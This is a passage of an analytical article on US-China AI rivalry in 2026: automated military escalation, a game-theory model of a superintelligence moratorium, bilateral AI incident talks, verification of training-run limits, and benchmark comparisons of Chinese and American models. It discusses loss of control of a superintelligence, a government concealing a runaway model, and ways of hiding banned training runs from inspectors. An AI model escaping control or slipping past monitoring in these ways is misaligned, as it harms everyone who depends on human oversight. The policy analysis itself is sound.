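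They might have to decide quickly, which is the second danger. In court filings of June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the targeting system in which Grok was used had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. This is one target roughly every three minutes. Against an opponent with similar tools, a crisis could get out of hand as follows:

1. One side lets software choose and launch some responses, because its officers would take too long.
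2. The other side fears that it will lose its forces before its own officers can react, so it does the same.
3. During a standoff, a false radar reading or a stray drone sets off a response from one side's software, and the other side's software answers.
4. Political leaders hear of the fighting after several exchanges and have to stop a battle that none of them ordered.

Something similar already happens on stock exchanges, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes" within minutes. Regulators use circuit breakers to suspend trading when prices move too fast. No regulator could do this in a war, so the two governments would have to agree on similar safeguards themselves. Scharre expects the problem to be worst in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, while armies and fleets still depend on fuel and supplies.

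Rendall and colleagues worry that the pressure could extend to nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that people will keep control of launch decisions. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating those decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it.

The third danger is that neither side knows how strong the other is. Satellites can count missile silos and ships, though Americans once badly overestimated even the Soviet missile force. A drone looks the same before and after a software update that makes it far more effective. Tests of AI are also imprecise, so even the owner may misjudge what a system can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. Fear of a surprise attack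 could also make leaders quicker to shoot in a crisis, even if such an attack would have failed.

### Whether better information could steady a crisis

AI might also make war less likely. Many wars and near-wars have involved leaders who misread each other, and software that sifts satellite images and intercepted signals could show that a rival's exercise was only an exercise. It could also help inspectors monitor an arms control agreement. It does not get tired or frightened, and may be less prone than people to some errors of judgement. Rendall and colleagues grant all of this, although they are thinking mainly of AGI, not the systems that armed forces have now.

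If American software could show that China was not preparing to attack, both countries would be safer. If the same software could find China's mobile missile launchers, it would reassure American leaders but give Chinese leaders good reason to fear a first strike. The two abilities are hard to separate because both come from watching the other side's forces closely.

Leaders would also need reason to trust the software's output. An opponent can feed it false data, and AI can miss things that people grasp easily. The political scientist Kenneth Payne suggests that during the Cuban missile crisis, an AI built to assume that opponents always act rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. Thorough testing would catch some of these faults, and leaders with a few hours to spare could check a warning against other sources. Better information is therefore most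 likely to help where the two armed forces move more slowly than Hegseth wants the American forces to move.

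## Whether the two governments can hold each other to restraint

A common argument against a moratorium on superintelligence is that each government would gain by breaking it, so neither could rely on the other to keep it. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues used a model of two self-interested states to test whether each would gain by breaking it. They found that a state can prefer a moratorium for purely selfish reasons, mainly when it thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be much worse than losing the race. They also found conditions in which a moratorium collapses.

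### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In the model, each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is worth −C to both states. If C is 3, then compared with a safe loss, this disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that pauses is slower but never loses control. When luck plays only a small part, a state that races wins about 82% of the time against an equally capable rival that pauses.

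The paper's formulas then give these expected payoffs for one of two equally capable states:

| What the two states do | If C is 1 | If C is 3 | If C is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but they get 0.28 each if both race and 0.50 each if both pause. When C is 3, they face a coordination problem instead. A state that races against a paused rival gets 0.33 rather than 0.50, so it has no reason to break a pause that it expects the rival to keep. But it still races if the rival races, because pausing alone is the worst outcome.

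Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning the prize, worth 1, from 50% to 81.8%, a gain of 0.318. It also creates a 12.3% chance of disaster, in which the state loses the prize and a further C. The expected loss is 0.123 × (1 + C), which exceeds the gain when C is above about 1.6, so each state then prefers to pause if its rival does. When C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races.

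Between those two values, the states need some trust, but less as the danger grows. When C is 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 48% likely to pause. When C is 6, that threshold falls to 13%.

A smaller prize also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, C has to pass only about 0.8 before neither state wants to break it. More uncertainty about who would win has almost the same effect, because racing then gives a state less of an advantage.

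A large lead makes a pause harder to agree on. If one state's lead is twice the ground a state can gain by racing, the leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader pauses, so it will race unless C is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Dodge and Hochberg expect something close to it from China, although they would never advise the leader to pause.

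### What could break a moratorium

The value of C that matters is each leader's own estimate. Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. But American policy has since moved the other way. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and in September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Most of the paper's evidence is also Western, so it reveals little about how Xi sees the danger.

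Roussel and colleagues also assume that if both states pause, one of them eventually builds a superintelligence that is certain to be safe, which is why each state gets 0.50. If the extra time removed only part of the danger, or if the moratorium never ended, a pause would be worth less to both.

The model treats each country as a single player that chooses once. In practice, an American president faces an election every four years and may care more about winning it than about a disaster that might come later. The loser of the race might also still build its own superintelligence and risk losing control of it.

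Above all, a government has to know what its rival is doing. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a one-sided moratorium because it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the model, this objection holds for two equal states unless C is above 8.9.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement between the two governments limits how fast either develops AI. They recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and, by both governments' accounts, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments created no way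 to check compliance with this statement, which did not cover conventional weapons or the software that warns of a nuclear attack.

Direct talks on AI safety then stalled until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

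According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the earlier talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The new talks run through Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, both of whom also negotiate on trade. That makes it easier for either side to link AI safety to other demands. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

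Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the presidents adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that month. Each government then published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both the White House's wording and the text from China's State Council. The State Council's text matches *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

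| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' commitments are nearly identical, and both lack detail. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, not the term that the White House said both presidents had adopted. Neither government defined "incident", which may cause more trouble than the difference in terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,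 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* contains a fuller design, in which officials would share information routinely, follow set procedures for notifying each other, and review each incident together afterwards. The design borrows from an existing agreement under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea, and it would leave accidents with military AI to existing defence channels. Those channels may improve, since the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help if a drone sank a ship by mistake, whether or not anyone had slowed AI development.

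A warning channel depends on candour. A government that reports a runaway model admits that its controls have failed, so it may prefer to say nothing until the damage is visible abroad.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not commit to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had already resisted calls for a slowdown because he thought it would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

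The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced what sounded like a larger step. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

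The missing text matters because "involved" can be read loosely or strictly. Under a loose reading, an officer who approves a new target every three minutes, roughly the pace of the American strikes on Iran, is involved in each decision but may have little time to question the software. A strict reading would forbid ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which neither navy is likely to give up. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

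### What American companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, a few days after the Washington summit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
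2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties, although the signatories say it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. It does not require companies to publish the audits, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much by speeding up.

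No Chinese company signed, so the accord does nothing directly to reassure Washington about Beijing. It might eventually help reassure Beijing about Washington, if the auditors became good enough for foreign officials to trust and the companies let those officials see the results. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, but a rival government has no way to confirm such a promise.

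### What inspectors could check

A moratorium would have to limit things that outsiders can observe. The best candidates are the chips and buildings needed to train a very large model:

| What the agreement limits | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, counts on site | Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity supply, visits | Small sites, and the purpose of work at large ones |
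| Training runs | Operators' logs, monitoring equipment on site | Runs split into parts or disguised as ordinary use |
| Finished models | Tests that both sides accept | Secret copies and better versions kept elsewhere |

New methods are the hardest to inspect because a researcher can memorize a better way to train a model. A finished model is also hard to inspect because it fits on a few storage drives.

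Dodge and Hochberg go further and call meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign, without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article. The example is a strong objection to an agreement that allows civilian AI but bans military AI, but a weaker one to a limit on very large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for.

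If the two governments banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a secret site with 100,000 advanced chips could finish a run of that size in about twelve days, while a site with 1,000 would need more than three years. The agreement could therefore work despite some chip smuggling, but not if one side hid a data centre of the largest kind. The amount of smuggling it could tolerate would shrink as chips and training methods improved, so the governments would have to keep lowering the limit or looking for smaller sites.

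The payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model also show roughly how good inspectors would have to be. Suppose inspectors either detect cheating early enough for the other government to race on equal terms or miss it completely. If C is 0, meaning a disaster is no worse than losing, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 72%. If C is 1, that threshold falls to 24%. If C is above 1.6, cheating is not worthwhile even without inspectors, but each government may still want them because it cannot be sure that the other fears a disaster as much as it does.

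Detecting a violation quickly is as important as being likely to detect it. A moratorium would leave existing data centres in place, and a government could switch one from serving customers to training a new model. If a banned training run takes twelve days, a yearly inspection would find it far too late. Monitors would have to be on site all the time, and companies would worry that the monitors were stealing secrets. Neither government has publicly offered to accept such monitoring.

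### Whether China would keep its word

Dodge and Hochberg think China's record on trade agreements shows that an AI treaty would not restrain it, whatever the arrangements for inspection. They argue that China has accepted the benefits of those agreements while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing the obligations. It gains access to markets where courts uphold the agreement, and shields its own market.

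Their older examples concern enforcement more than detection. The other signatories of the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was breaking it but lacked the will to act, so better inspectors would have made little difference. Treaties also kept Americans from learning about the banned weapons, while a country that cheated could keep learning. Even friendly arrangements could backfire, as when some of the nuclear technology and training meant for civilian use under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, ended up in weapons programmes.

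Smuggling provides more recent evidence. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If American officials struggle to track chips designed by American companies, they would have even more trouble counting those chips inside China.

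The trade record is a good guide to an AI treaty only if cheating would bring the same kind of benefit. A government that breaks a trade agreement benefits at others' expense, but one that loses control of a superintelligence suffers too. So if Chinese leaders take that danger seriously, they have a reason to comply that they never had with tariffs. Xi said in Washington that AI must always stay "under human control", but that is easy to say and makes Beijing look responsible. In July China also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour.

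History is also less one-sided than their examples suggest. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, eliminating a whole class of weapons, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in 2019. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and if one side broke an agreement by building a superintelligence, the other might not have decades to respond.

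Dodge and Hochberg's own policy needs some of the same tools as a treaty. They want to deny China chips, cloud access and chipmaking equipment, and think strict controls could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years. That requires officials to track chips much better than they do now. Anyone who thinks officials can learn to do this should also be more hopeful about verifying a treaty's limit on chips. Evasion is a bigger risk under a treaty, though, because the treaty might then restrain only the United States, whereas export controls still slow China down even if some chips get through.

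Beijing also has reasons for doubt. A new American president could abandon a predecessor's agreement, and the companies that Chinese officials would most want to inspect are private and secretive. Some Chinese scholars would therefore start with narrower problems. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that the two countries should ask where cooperation is practical rather than whether to cooperate, and lists misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups among the shared risks. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, so neither has much reason to cheat on an agreement to prevent it.

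Dario Amodei proposed a similar start at the Security Council in September. He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, the last of his three steps.

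## Who leads now, and how the gap is measured

American companies have the strongest general-purpose AI models, but evaluators disagree about how far behind the best Chinese models are. Estimates of the gap published in 2026 include eight months, two months and 3%. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". The evaluators disagree partly because both countries kept releasing new models. But evaluators testing the same model in the same month can also reach very different answers, as they did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

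### Two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek previewed V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the United States government's AI testing body, ran its own evaluation the same month and concluded that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

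CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, in five fields. These six show where V4 Pro did well and where it did not:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
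| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three. CAISI keeps PortBench secret, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used, so developers could not easily have trained their models on them. But the hacking challenges are public, so secrecy cannot explain all the difference.

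CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones where V4 Pro did worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This suggests DeepSeek reported its results accurately, and that CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mainly about which tests to count.

CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on contest mathematics, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% compared with GPT-5's 74%.

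In June 2026, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, then two months old, and that of the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old. Chinese progress may not explain all of the fall from eight months to six, because CAISI left the abstract puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weak points, out of the second evaluation.

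### How item response theory works

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Someone who gets half the questions right in a hard exam may know more than someone who gets three quarters right in an easy one. The method therefore estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI treats models as the people and tasks as the questions. Its formula is:

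p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, x is 0 and p is 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

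Under this formula, the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI rescales ability so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). CAISI's later reports describe the scale slightly differently, as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which gives about 14 times.

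Multiplying the odds by 12.5 does not make success 12.5 times as likely:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 96% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 58% |

The same difference in ability can produce a very small gap in scores on easy tasks and a very large one on hard tasks. V4 Pro could therefore score within three points of GPT-5.5 in contest mathematics and still be far less capable. A developer can make its model look close to the frontier by reporting accurate scores on easy benchmarks.

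The method's main weakness is that it reduces each model's ability to a single score. V4 Pro was closer to the American models in mathematics than in hacking, so the 460-point gap is an average across fields and may not describe any of them well. Each of the two scores also has a margin of error of 28 points.

### Turning scores into months

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150, but adds a number for each benchmark that describes how steeply scores rise with ability. For every day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model and worked out how long ago the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The average gap was seven months. It ranged from four to 14 months, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. Every model at the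 frontier in that period was American.

These data end in December 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. The open models were four months behind on average. But Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it had at least a 5% chance of being the better one, given the uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

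A small change in score can also move the gap by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9, just below the 150 that GPT-5 had reached the previous August. By the stricter rule, it was eight months behind. Two weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. No American model had passed that level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the gap fell to five months. The two Chinese scores differ by less than their margins of error, but the gap shrank by three months because American scores had barely risen between August and November and Kimi K2.6 scored just above them.

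The gap in points was steadier, averaging 8, with a likely range of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other indexes have long given shorter gaps. In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. By the end of that year, Epoch's method had never given a gap below four months.

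### What a percentage leaves out

Stanford University's annual AI Index said in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed". As of March, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the two models were 39 points apart.

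With a 39-point gap, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, compared with 50% if the models were equal. The 2.7% figure is 39 points divided by a rating of about 1,450. It has no useful meaning because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters would prefer the American model exactly as often, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

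Even the 56% measures taste more than ability. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, warns that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences. In the first week of September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with 1507 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, was twelfth with 1489. Despite K3's rank, the 18-point gap implies that voters would have preferred Fable 5 to it only about 53% of the time. Both models can probably answer many everyday questions well, which would hide a difference that matters in harder work.

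Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, also reports the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. The article links the drop to two Chinese models earning places on LiveBench, a ranking of language models. China Daily reports that the gap fell again, to about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

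A percentage difference between test scores has a real zero, but its size depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 3% behind GPT-5.5 in contest mathematics and 55% behind in hacking. A reader who doesn't know how hard the questions were cannot tell whether 3% is a small gap or a large one.

### Kimi K3, close to the front and far behind it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). Artificial Analysis (2026) put it within three points of Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, at about a third of the cost per task.

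A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test had two main exercises. In the first, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the second, they tried to exploit 41 real faults in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of success was running any code they chose on the target.

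| | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Faults that let the model run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the network attack on average. But it was far behind the American models, even though it had just ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index.

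The test network had no defenders, and the evaluators could run only a few tests on Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. They also switched off the safeguards that stop the American models from helping hackers, to measure those models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap could therefore have been much smaller, or even reversed, for an ordinary user who wanted help with hacking.

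### Looking backward and forward

Most estimates in months measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady pace. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps for Kimi K3.

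The backward-looking gap depended on the index and the method. One method places Kimi K3 between the American models with the nearest scores and estimates the gap from their release dates. The other fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines, so one unusually good model affects the result less.

| Index | Nearest American models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
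| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The indexes differ so much because they emphasize different skills. According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index then gave 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, both of which suited Kimi K3. The ECI calculation included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

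For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners on 7 April. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Mythos Preview has an estimated ECI of 161 and Kimi K3 about 155.5, so Moonshot had 5.5 points to make up.
2. Moonshot's models had been improving by about 13.8 points a year. At that pace, 5.5 points take almost five months.
3. Mythos Preview was already more than three months old when Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot would therefore match it about eight months after its release.

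The fitted trend gives a slightly longer gap of 8.6 months for Moonshot, and the trend for all leading Chinese models gives 11 months. Both figures assume that past trends continue. The backward-looking measure on the same index put Kimi K3 about five months behind, while these trends imply that China would need almost nine months or more to match the best American model. The five-month figure leaves out Mythos Preview because Kimi K3 had not come close to its level.

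The forward-looking figure is much less certain. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a likely range of 158 to 166. Moonshot would have needed about two more months to match a score of 158, and about nine to match 166.

The backward-looking gap is useful for judging what Chinese companies can offer today. A government worried about a new American ability, such as finding thousands of software faults, needs the forward-looking gap, because it measures how long China will take to gain that ability.

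### The lead since October

By mid-September, Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, brought the company back to within three points of the leader.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to benchmarks with private questions or hidden answers. The change widened the top model's lead over the best open model from three points to 12, without any new model. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 46.

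By early December the lead had grown to 18 points. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) gives the scores as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best Chinese model ranked twelfth, and the top ten were all American. The first nine points of the increase came from a change of tests, but the next six came almost entirely from better American models, so the United States did pull ahead in those weeks.

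When Artificial Analysis made more of its index's questions private, it also replaced several subjects, so the total doesn't show how much of the nine points came from secrecy and how much from harder or different tasks. 祁, who runs an AI business, thinks the new index is fairer because it tests whether models can do difficult work by themselves, which is a reasonable view. Scores from different versions are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 53 points on the index in September and 57 on the new one.

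DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shows how much the choice of tests still matters. The model had cut Bloomberg Intelligence's gap to 3%, but an October update of it scored only 32 on the new index, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much less capable model than Opus 5.5. Yet it beat two American models on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the index's private benchmarks, which grades changes to real software on whether its maintainers would accept them. V4.1 Flash scored 28%, compared with 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

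All these figures are for models that work mainly with text and code. Chinese companies are closer to the front in video. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three of Arena's video ranking in September, and 祁 counts ByteDance's Seedance among the world's leading video models.

### Practised tests and hidden models

Developers can train a model on published benchmark questions, or on similar ones, until its scores improve faster than its general ability. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models train harder for the public ones. If so, indexes built on public benchmarks understate the American lead. This evidence is only suggestive, because private benchmarks are often newer and harder too, and hard tasks reveal larger differences even between models that have never seen similar questions.

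Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 included 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. An average of these results would be a poor measure of general ability.

The measured gap also depends on release dates. It is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, when newspapers are most likely to write about it, and grows again with each new American model. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a release. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before outside partners could. Counting from February would lengthen scaling01's forward-looking gap to about ten months.

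Some American models don't appear in the rankings because companies withhold them for safety, competitive or legal reasons. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because they didn't know what the government would allow. This was plausible, since the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market just weeks earlier. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the true gap. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those.

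### Evaluators with a stake in the answer

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips. It isn't obvious which result would suit the department, since a wide gap would suggest that the controls are working and a narrow one would help officials who want stricter controls. Outsiders can't check results from a secret benchmark such as PortBench, so they have to take more on trust from CAISI than from an evaluator using public tests.

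There are some reasons to trust CAISI's estimate. Epoch, which is not a government body, also puts the gap at several months, and the British government took part in the tests of Kimi K3. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. CAISI also used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without them.

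The October article in China Daily, which is owned by the Chinese state, opened with the 3% gap. It quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Other Chinese experts in the article were less positive. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, where CAISI had also found the largest gaps.

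## Whether data and privacy law favour China

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China, made a well-known forecast in *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. He predicted that China would have a slight lead over the United States in AI within five years, or by about 2023, according to Xing (2018), in *A tale of two tech giants*. His main reason was that China had far more data. People still make this argument, and often add that Chinese companies can use personal data as they like while Western companies cannot. If they are right, the American lead is fragile, because China will still have hundreds of millions of smartphone users whatever happens to chips or money.

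### Lee's argument

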